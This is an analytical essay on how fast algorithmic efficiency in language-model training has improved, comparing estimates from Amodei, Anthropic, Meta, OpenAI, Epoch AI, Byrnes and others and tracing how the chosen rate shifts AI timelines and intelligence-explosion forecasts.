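The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the current rate was "maybe ~4x/year". He describes progress in terms of "compute multipliers". A multiplier of 2 halves the cost of reaching a given score, so a developer could score 40% on a coding task with a $5 million model instead of a $10 million one, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. He says every leading company regularly finds many multipliers, most of them small (about 1.2), some about 2, and occasionally one of about 10.

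Despite the name, these examples are in dollars. Amodei counts better use of existing hardware as a source of multipliers, and adds that new chips have the same effect. Amodei's guess of 4 times a year updates a figure of 1.68 from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team. The older figure is the AlexNet result, a halving time of 16 months, expressed as a yearly rate. Amodei thought progress had probably sped up since then, and noted that the older figure left out efficiency and hardware.

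The figure of 4 may therefore include cheaper chips. If it does, and computing costs fall by 30% a year, as the MIT group assumed in its price study, better methods account for a factor of 4/1.43, or 2.8. That happens to equal Ho and colleagues' estimate from loss data.

Amodei also uses the figure as a rate of cost reduction, to judge whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was unusually cheap to train. On the normal trend, a model as good as the American models of about a year earlier should have cost a third to a quarter as much as they did. Amodei thought DeepSeek-V3 was worse than those models by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, so a cost of about an eighth of theirs would have been "on trend".

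The estimate mostly leaves out post-training. Amodei discusses the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models separately, as a new kind of scaling rather than a shift in the existing curve. The multipliers could include ordinary fine-tuning and better data, but Amodei mentions neither as an example. Companies were also spending little on reinforcement learning at the time, and Amodei wrote that raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. The figure is best read as an informed guess about the cost of pre-training in 2023 and 2024.

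### Anthropic's figure for post-training

Anthropic has published a separate figure for post-training, in a footnote to a safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out how the company planned to manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic wanted to define a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, so it needed an estimate of the normal speed. It multiplied three yearly factors for the period from 2018 to 2024:

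- Growth in the compute used to train leading models: 4.2
- Better algorithms: 2.8
- Post-training enhancements: 3

The product is about 35. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of such progress in one year, which is 35², or roughly 1,000.

The first two factors come from Epoch AI, and the 2.8 is Ho and colleagues' estimate. Anthropic describes the third only as an "informal estimate", and Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that Anthropic meant it to be taken seriously. The same policy required a full round of safety tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. Anthropic set the second threshold in months because, as it admits, it had no way to measure the gains from these techniques.

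Over six years, a rate of 3 times a year compounds to a factor of 729. Reaching that total would take two enhancements worth a factor of 27 each, near the top of Davidson and colleagues' typical range, that help with the same task and don't overlap. That could have happened in mathematics, but it is hard to believe as an average across tasks. The period also ended before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so the figure isn't an estimate of gains from reasoning training.

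Anthropic has since dropped the figure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, contains only a worked example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the gain in algorithmic efficiency includes post-training. The new numbers only illustrate what it means to double the rate of progress, so the change from 35 to 9 isn't a revised estimate. Anthropic now compares progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

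### Newer figures from Meta and OpenAI

Meta, in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), gave a figure with a clearer method. Over nine months, its researchers rebuilt their pre-training process, changing the model architecture, optimiser and data selection. They then fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared how many FLOP the old and new recipes needed to reach the same performance. The new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released a year earlier. Meta reports its reinforcement learning results separately, so the figure covers only pre-training.

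A tenfold gain in a year is far above the usual estimate of threefold. Some of it may come from catching up, since a company that replaces an outdated recipe can adopt in one step what its competitors discovered over several years. Meta describes the project as a "ground-up overhaul". Catching up may not explain the whole gain, because Meta also found the new recipe significantly more efficient than the leading base models it could compare. The result measures one developer's improvement on its own earlier work, and the field as a whole may have moved more slowly.

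OpenAI's most prominent figure comes from *AI progress and recommendations*, which says a reasonable estimate is that the cost of a given level of intelligence fell 40-fold a year over the previous few years. That is about three times Epoch AI's later average of 13-fold a year, but it matches Epoch AI's early estimate for the price of achieving GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. Like other price figures, it doesn't measure how fast training compute requirements fell.

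In September 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed data on its own research in *Research acceleration*. It reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter was at its highest since tracking began in January 2025. These figures measure the work that goes into research. OpenAI gave no figure for how much less compute its newer methods need, and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the measures it reported.

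### Byrnes's list of what changed

An outsider can also check whether the known innovations add up to the claimed rates. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried this in February 2026 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which divides progress since about 2018 into five categories. He has never trained a language model, and he wrote the piece quickly and asked for corrections. Readers' comments led to changes in several of the numbers.

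| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms | Mixture-of-experts, better optimisers | Probably under 10 times since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling |
| Long-context methods | Attention designs that need less memory | Probably very important, but no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20 times over a crude first attempt or 3 times over a later one, with a ceiling |
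| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic text, distillation, filtering | Important, but no general figure |
| Changes not counted as efficiency | Learning from human feedback, reasoning training, tools, handling images | None |

Byrnes's estimate for core algorithms multiplies three rough factors: 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5 for five smaller changes that the MIT group studied, and 2 for everything that group left out. At the upper end, this gives a ninefold gain, or about 30% a year.

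The factor of 2 allowed for everything else may be too low. A commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the MIT group hadn't tested, and estimated that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, was alone worth a factor of 2. A co-author also pointed out that the MIT paper covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023. It doesn't cover Muon, reinforcement learning or the newer long-context methods. For later years, the low total is based on Byrnes's judgement rather than the MIT experiments.

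The gains from long-context methods are hard to express as a single factor. The original Transformer could in principle read very long texts, but it needed so much memory that the chips were idle almost all the time. A 2019 design reduced the memory but lost some quality, and later designs recovered most of that loss. Another technique, YaRN, lets developers train mainly on short passages and then adapt the model to long ones with little extra training. The MIT experiments used very short passages, so they couldn't detect most of these benefits.

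Hardware-specific optimisation can save a lot of money, but Byrnes argues that the savings can't grow exponentially for long, because a chip can't run above its peak speed and a number can't take up less than one bit. Figures collected by a commenter support this. Training ran at 30% of peak speed for Megatron-LM on a single chip in 2019, 46% for PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and 39% for Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025. Engineers had to keep improving their software just to hold the percentage steady as the number of chips grew. Hardware-specific optimisation barely affects estimates measured in FLOP.

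### The charge of double counting

Byrnes found Amodei's figure of 4 times a year too high to reconcile with this list, since it would compound to about 16,000 times over seven years. After commenters objected that Amodei had given only the current rate, Byrnes settled on a total of at least 3,000 times. Byrnes reasoned that if a company had found even three tenfold improvements, those alone would multiply to a 1,000-fold gain.

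Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains as algorithmic progress. For example, if Anthropic doubled its number of chips, the connections between them could become a bottleneck, and the chips could drop from 60% of their peak speed to 40%. If engineers then brought the figure back to 60%, Amodei might count their work as a multiplier of 1.5. The company would be doing twice as many operations per second as before it bought the chips, but a forecaster who multiplied the doubling by 1.5 would overestimate the gain as threefold.

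In Byrnes's other example, Anthropic buys chips that support lower-precision numbers and adapts its training method to use them, and the price falls by a factor of 1.3. A forecaster could make the same error here by counting this reduction both as better hardware and as a better algorithm.

The warning is sound, but it applies mainly to people who reuse Amodei's rate of 4. Amodei openly includes hardware efficiency in the rate and uses it appropriately, to compare training costs. The error comes from multiplying it by growth in computing power or by the fall in chip prices. Anthropic's calculation of 35 avoids this error because its algorithmic factor of 2.8 comes from Ho and colleagues, who worked with model and dataset sizes instead of dollars.

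Amodei's statement is also consistent with a total lower than 3,000. If the rate was 1.68 a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 by 2025, the gain would be about 120-fold over those five years and about 330-fold over the seven years to 2025, and some of it could come from cheaper chips. Byrnes doubts that progress sped up much, because easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. One commenter disagreed, pointing to the growing number of researchers. Amodei gives no yearly figures that could settle the disagreement.

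### Can post-training count as efficiency?

Byrnes says reinforcement learning and fine-tuning are among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". A commenter replied that they can be quantified this way by comparing small models that have had this training with larger base models that haven't, much as Davidson and colleagues did.

Byrnes answered that the list was meant to explain two particular claims that didn't depend on post-training, not to play post-training down. Ho and colleagues had measured perplexity, and Amodei's passage on compute multipliers didn't seem to refer to reinforcement learning. The commenter agreed about the passage but still thought that much of the gain from reasoning training was algorithmic progress.

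The commenter is right that researchers can often measure post-training gains this way, except where no realistic amount of pre-training would let a base model catch up. Byrnes's low total for core algorithms is compatible with fast overall progress because it excludes the improvements developers have concentrated on since 2024 and all the gains from data.

### Millidge's case for data

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that forecasters misuse the term "algorithmic progress" when they apply it to everything that growth in compute doesn't explain. Millidge would split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and thinks data accounts for much of what people credit to algorithms.

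The argument rests on how developers work, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers the best case for this view. He highlights the change from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks developers care about. Companies also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies human-written training examples, had revenue of over $1 billion. Microsoft's small Phi models, trained largely on synthetic text, performed well for their size. Millidge also compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which has a very similar design but far lower scores.

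None of this measures how much compute better data saves. High spending shows that companies expect data to help, but they may be paying for new abilities rather than to reduce training compute. Millidge suggested testing the claim by training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. The experiment described on Dwarkesh Patel's website later did roughly that. In it, newer data saved more compute than newer recipes did, which supports Millidge, at least for small models and easy benchmarks.

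An exchange under Byrnes's post shows how hard it can be to tell from published results whether a gain came from algorithms or training data. A commenter noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model family from 2021, reached the same score on a common-sense test as two families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, and took this as a sign that DeepMind had algorithmic advantages it hadn't described. Byrnes instead pointed to Gopher's training data, which had about 20 times as much text from books. Private algorithms could also explain Gopher's lead, but newer public ones can't, because Gopher was the oldest of the three families.

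The MIT group's experiments don't settle the question either. Some readers assumed that data must explain the difference between the group's total and the historical estimate, but a co-author has clarified that the group doesn't claim this. The group measured efficiency by loss, which can miss much of the effect of better data on benchmark scores. The difference could also come from tokenizers or many small innovations.

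The distinction between algorithms and data is less clear in post-training. The commenter who defended reinforcement learning pointed out to Byrnes that practice problems for reasoning models would be useless without an algorithm that could learn from them. Some systems also create their own training data by playing against themselves. In such cases the algorithm and the data produce the gain together, and there may be no correct way to divide it between them.

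Distillation raises a similar issue for the cost of running models. The commenter argued that it should give a single gain when developers first adopt it, because small and large models improve together after that. Byrnes replied that one developer might distil an older large model into a model with 100 billion parameters, while another uses the same technique to distil a newer, better one into a model with 40 billion and gets the same scores. The second model is cheaper to run because the large model it was distilled from was better. The commenter accepted this. Distillation can therefore keep lowering prices for as long as the best models keep getting better, and Byrnes thinks this is the main reason for the threefold yearly fall in the MIT price study.

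### GPT-2's performance for $73

Byrnes checked the list against nanochat, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training small language models. Karpathy reported that nanochat matched GPT-2 on CORE, a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, after three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost $73. According to Karpathy, OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that comes to about $43,000.

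The cost therefore fell almost 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months. Byrnes suggests this split:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.3 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.3 |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.3 |
| Total | 600 | 2.5 |

In this split, better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations and account for a factor of 40, or a factor of about 1.7 per year. Counting the whole 600-fold fall in cost as algorithmic progress would give a factor of 2.5 per year. That is close to the usual estimate for pre-training, but it includes savings that don't come from reducing the number of operations.

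Only the total comes from reported costs. Byrnes chose the other factors to show that his list of improvements could explain the total, and didn't test them separately. The hardware factor of about 6 is based on an assumed 30% yearly improvement in computing per dollar over seven years (1.3⁷ ≈ 6), not on a comparison of the two machines. If the true factor were 12, the other improvements together would have cut the cost by a factor of 50 instead of 100.

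The factors for data and algorithms may also overlap. In the experiment on Patel's website, their combined gain was only 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 24 over seven years. At that rate, cheaper hardware and optimisation would have to account for a factor of 25 here rather than 15. Researchers could check this by training nanochat's model on text like GPT-2's, which came from pages linked on Reddit, instead of nanochat's educational web pages.

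The comparison makes Amodei's estimate look less strange, because a 600-fold fall in seven years is larger than the 330-fold total we get by assuming the rate rose steadily from 1.68 to 4. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and frontier costs may have fallen at a different rate. GPT-2 was also a plain text predictor, so matching it doesn't require the abilities that developers now add through reasoning training.

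### Ho's estimate of 10 times a year

After reviewing the published estimates, Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed that the rate of algorithmic progress is about 10× a year (80% interval 2× to 50×). This is an overall judgement that includes the compute used for both pre-training and post-training, and Ho added that it might change from day to day.

The estimate of 10 times a year falls within the range of central estimates from the benchmark studies, which run from about 3 to 20 times a year in Ho's survey. It did not come from a single calculation. Ho considers the agreement between different methods and gives some weight to Amodei's figure. Ho also thinks that training towards benchmarks has inflated the measured rates, but only slightly, because models also improve at other tasks.

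These sources are not fully independent. Ho led or co-led several of the studies in the survey, and many of the studies use overlapping sets of models and compute estimates. Amodei's figure of 4 seems to describe the cost of pre-training. None of the sources measures how post-training efficiency changes from year to year.

Ho also finds a rate of 10 times a year hard to explain. At that rate, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between the releases of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks that better data and innovations that help more at large scale both contributed, but isn't sure that together they explain the whole gain.

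The problem is smaller if the figure of 10 describes only recent years. Ho acknowledges that progress may have sped up as developers began to focus on post-training. In that case, the figure could be about right for 2025 but far too high for 2019.

Dividing Ho's 10 by the pre-training estimate of 3 does not give a reliable rate for post-training. Ho didn't build the estimate by multiplying separate rates, and several of the benchmark studies behind it suggest that pre-training efficiency alone may have improved by a factor of more than 3 a year. The result of the division, 3.3, is close to Anthropic's informal 3 but gives it little support.

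## How forecasts use the rate and what a mistaken scope does to them

Forecasters use algorithmic progress mainly to project effective compute. They multiply the yearly growth in training compute by the yearly gain in efficiency, then compound the product. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and about 3,400-fold in three years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and 125,000-fold in three years.

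How much this difference changes a forecast date depends on how fast compute itself grows. The table shows how long a millionfold increase in effective compute would take. The last column uses compute growth of 1.55 times a year, the rate that Lifland (2025), in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, expects from about 2031.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute after three years, with compute growing 5× a year | Years to a millionfold increase, compute growing 5× | Years to a millionfold increase, compute growing 1.55× |
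|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,400-fold | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| 6 times | 27,000-fold | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| 10 times | 125,000-fold | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Using a rate of 3 instead of 10 delays the forecast by about a year and a half while compute grows quickly, and by four years once compute growth slows.

Errors of this kind have already affected well-known forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the human brain, put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. Epoch AI notes that this may have been over a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040. With newer figures for compute and algorithms, its median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

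### When two rates can be multiplied

A forecaster can multiply a pre-training rate by a post-training rate if neither includes any of the other's gains. The pre-training rate should come from loss or from tests of base models. The post-training rate should measure how much a post-trained model's advantage over a base model grows each year, on the same kind of task. Anthropic's old calculation of 35 times a year kept the two rates separate.

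A forecaster counts post-training twice by taking a rate from the benchmark scores of released models, which already include post-training gains, and then adding those gains again. Suppose pre-training efficiency improves threefold in a year and post-training twofold. The scores of released models then show a sixfold gain. Multiplying by 2 again for post-training makes it twelvefold, which compounds over three years to a gain of 1,728 instead of 216.

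The compute figure can cause the same error. In a hypothetical example, last year's model used 10²⁵ FLOP, all in pre-training. This year's model uses 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training and another 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in reinforcement learning, and it performs as well as last year's methods would have with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute has therefore grown 15-fold.

| Compute counted | Growth in compute | Efficiency gain | Product |
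|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training in both figures | 2.5 | 6 | 15 |
| All training in both figures | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| All training for growth, pre-training for efficiency | 5 | 6 | 30 |

A forecaster can use either way of counting, as long as it is the same for both figures. A forecaster who mixes them counts the reinforcement learning compute twice. This mistake is easy to make with the benchmark studies, because their efficiency gains mostly leave out post-training compute.

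In notes for an update to the AI 2027 scenario's timelines, Lifland aimed to count post-training enhancements only to the extent that other estimates missed them, and excluded distillation because the forecast concerned frontier models. The evidence suggested algorithmic progress of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times a year for text prediction and general-knowledge tests, and over 10 times a year for mathematics and coding. Lifland settled on about 4 times a year, then raised the estimate to 6.3 to allow for innovations that help more at larger scale.

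That last step is debatable. Comparisons between released models already include some of the benefit of scale, because developers trained those models with the large amounts of compute available at the time. The adjustment also makes sense only if compute keeps growing.

Lifland also calculated the gain in training efficiency that falling prices would imply. If running costs were proportional to model size and every developer used the Chinchilla recipe, a 40-fold yearly fall in price would imply a 1,600-fold fall in training compute. Lifland rejected this figure as far too high because most of the fall in price came from distillation, overtraining of small models and tuning to benchmarks.

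### What current forecasting models include

Older forecasts couldn't include post-training gains because they took their rates from other fields. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts with the rate for computer vision, multiplies it by a factor for how well it transfers to more advanced models, and slows progress as it nears a ceiling.

Newer forecasting models tend to combine everything except compute in one term. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a single efficiency multiplier, which grows fivefold a year as of January 2026. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, calls its inputs "basically educated guesses". Kwa doesn't specify whether the multiplier includes post-training, but in effect it does, because it has to cover every improvement besides compute that helps AI take over research tasks.

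Kwa also assumes that training and inference efficiency improve at the same rate. This is convenient but doubtful, since a threefold gain in training efficiency may make inference only about 1.7 times more efficient per token. In Kwa's forecast, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. That is close to the 15-fold growth from combining Epoch AI's compute trend with algorithmic progress of threefold a year, but the two forecasts would diverge if compute stopped growing.

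A different rate of algorithmic progress would change the model's forecast of automation. Depending on the model's settings, moving from 50% to 73% automation of AI research takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. If it takes 20 times as much, the move would take about 14 months at Kwa's rate of 5, 18 months at a rate of 3 and 11 months at a rate of 10, ignoring any speed-up from the automation itself. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in such forecasts.

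The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates METR's time horizons for coding tasks to estimate how much effective compute full automation of coding will take. Its model has no separate term for data, which amounts to assuming that data improves in proportion to algorithms. METR measures the time horizons on finished language models, so the horizons reflect gains from post-training.

Anchoring a forecast to a capability trend partly protects it from a mistaken estimate of algorithmic progress. If time horizons have grown steadily while effective compute grew 15-fold or 50-fold a year, either figure leads to the same forecast as long as that growth continues. The forecasts differ if growth changes. For example, if compute growth slowed from 5 times a year to 1.55, progress would fall to 57% of its former speed with an algorithmic rate of 3 times a year, but only to 70% with a rate of 10.

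The algorithmic rate might slow as well. One of the AI Futures Model's authors thinks rapid growth in reinforcement learning may explain why scores on several benchmarks have risen faster since 2024. Developers can't keep increasing reinforcement learning that quickly once it makes up most of training compute, so a rate measured during those years could be too high for later ones.

Whitfill and colleagues go further and assume that algorithmic progress depends entirely on the compute available for experiments. In their projection, a slowdown in compute growth therefore slows algorithmic progress too. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and it rules out a software-only explosion.

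### From a yearly rate to an intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems that do AI research improve their own algorithms, and each improvement speeds up the next, without any need for more hardware. Many models of this process depend on a parameter called r, the returns to research. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

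r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose AI systems do all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles how much research they can do. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows down.

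The growth rates in the formula are logarithmic, so replacing 3 times a year with 10 times a year, while leaving the research inputs unchanged, multiplies r by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. An estimate of 0.7 for r would become 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 20% less time than the last, rather than 35% more.

Research inputs are hard to measure too. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI newsletter from November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Research compute grew by 1.3 log points a year and staff by 0.85. They gave compute a weight of about two-thirds, based on its estimated share of research spending. With algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, r is just below 1. If they had counted only staff as an input, r would have been 1.3.

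But during a software explosion, the compute available for experiments would stay roughly fixed while AI labour grew. In Ho and Whitfill's baseline version of the model, this means multiplying r by the weight on labour, which cuts r by about two-thirds.

Other researchers give compute less weight. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that weights research compute at 0.45 and labour at 0.55. The table combines both sets of weights with Ho and Whitfill's growth rates.

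| Algorithmic progress per year | Weight on research compute | r | r with research compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 10 times | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 3 times | 0.45 | 1.04 | 0.57 |
| 10 times | 0.45 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

With research compute fixed, r stays above 1 only when fast progress is combined with a low weight on compute, so the yearly rate matters a great deal but doesn't determine the result by itself.

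The rate of 10 in this calculation may also be wrong for the period, since Ho isn't sure how fast progress was before the recent rise of post-training. If the rate was 3 for six years and 10 for the next two, the average over all eight years would be about 4, and r would be only 1.3 times as high as with a constant rate of 3. Researchers need to measure efficiency and inputs over the same years, and if they include post-training in the rate, they also need to count the people and compute devoted to it as inputs.

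Estimates of r usually rely on training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. If inference efficiency grew only as the square root of training efficiency, and companies used the gains only to run more copies, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Companies could also use the gains to train more capable AI researchers, which would lower that threshold.

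The AI Futures Project avoids some of these problems by modelling "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In its median case, if only research taste improves after full automation, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of its simulations, the doublings get faster.

### If the gains depend on growing compute

Some innovations save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs, so past efficiency gains partly reflect growth in compute. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, mixture-of-experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in small runs and by a factor of 4 once training compute has grown a thousandfold. Using the factor of 4 in the formula for r counts a benefit that wouldn't appear during a software explosion, when training compute would be nearly constant.

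In Forethought's reading of the MIT experiments, holding compute fixed lengthened the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to 13. That correction would multiply r by 0.54 and almost cancel the increase from replacing 3 with 10, although the 13-month figure is only a rough guide.

Davidson accepts the objection but thinks its effect on companies' own estimates is small. A company probably compares its new methods with those it used a few months or a year earlier, during which training compute has grown only a little. An older innovation is part of both recipes, so the comparison leaves out most of its growing advantage over the method it replaced. Davidson describes two ways to calculate the gain, using the following invented figures:

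| | Using the new model's full compute | Using the old model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute 2025 methods would need to match it | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |

The calculation in the right-hand column is better for predicting an explosion because it holds training compute fixed. Using it in this example would lower r by about a quarter. Even a reduction of that size matters near the threshold, since it would lower the 1.2 in the earlier table to 0.9.

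Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies come from the calculation in the left-hand column. If so, the correction might be modest. This argument doesn't apply to published estimates that compare recent models with much older designs.

Fixed compute could also change which innovations researchers find. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new set of useful methods discoverable. If compute stopped growing, researchers might use up the current set. But if an explosion began after much more scaling, many methods that are useless today could have become useful. Scale dependence could therefore make an explosion more or less likely.

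Ho now considers an explosion less likely because of compute bottlenecks, but doesn't rule it out. Improvements in data may depend less on scale, and AI systems might make rapid progress just by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho still sees about a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year.

### Matching the rate to the question

Forecasters need a catch-up rate to predict how quickly existing capabilities will spread. Suppose a leading model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a smaller developer has only enough compute for 10²⁴. If the compute needed to match the model falls 3-fold a year, which is the pre-training rate, the smaller developer will be able to match it in about four years. If it falls 20-fold a year, which MIRI's analysis gives as its overall expectation for catch-up, this will take about 18 months. A government that used the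 pre-training rate could have far less time to prepare than it expected. The catch-up rate should include distillation and post-training, because a smaller developer can use both.

The same rate would badly distort a forecast of frontier capabilities. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute would grow a millionfold in three years at a rate of 20 times a year, compared with about 3,400-fold at 3 times a year.

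Forecasters of automated research need the frontier rate, preferably measured with training compute held fixed. Distillation shouldn't count towards this rate, because it doesn't advance the frontier. Post-training should count where it makes the best systems more capable, and the compute it uses should be counted too.

Assessing limits on training compute also requires a fixed-compute rate. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the cap would match a current run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after five years. If efficiency at fixed compute doubled only every 13 months, the capped run would match a current run of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap would remain effective for longer and the case for also restricting research would be weaker. But if developers could distil existing larger models,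 the catch-up rate would again be the relevant one.

### Company data and experiments

Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to judge whether a software explosion is likely. To do the two calculations above, outsiders would need the old methods' scaling curve and the new methods' performance at both the old and new amounts of compute. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also argues for releasing such data, which companies now keep private.

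Giving outside evaluators access solves only part of the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw confidential evidence about the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it did so to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

METR's main result also shows how hard it is to convert a change in capabilities into a rate of algorithmic progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute had been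 growing 15-fold a year, with training compute contributing a factor of five, then a doubled pace implies algorithmic progress of 45 times a year, while a speed-up of 1.1 implies only about 4 times.

The causes of the current acceleration are also disputed. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to less than half.

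Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would be more useful than further analysis of the existing data. Counts of language-processing papers leave out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in Transformers, which came from computer vision, and figures for company staff and compute leave out academic research. The standard formula for r was also designed for whole economies growing by a few percent a year, so it may fail when research inputs grow by orders of magnitude.

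They suggest isolating the contribution of data. The experiment described on Dwarkesh Patel's website has since done this at small scale. They also propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress each group makes. This would test how much weight to give research compute in the formula for r. Other experiments could check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

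Such experiments would remove many of the biases in the historical data, but Ho and Whitfill don't expect them to settle the debate. Researchers could still interpret the results with the wrong model, and only a few developers have enough compute to run tests at the scale of frontier models.
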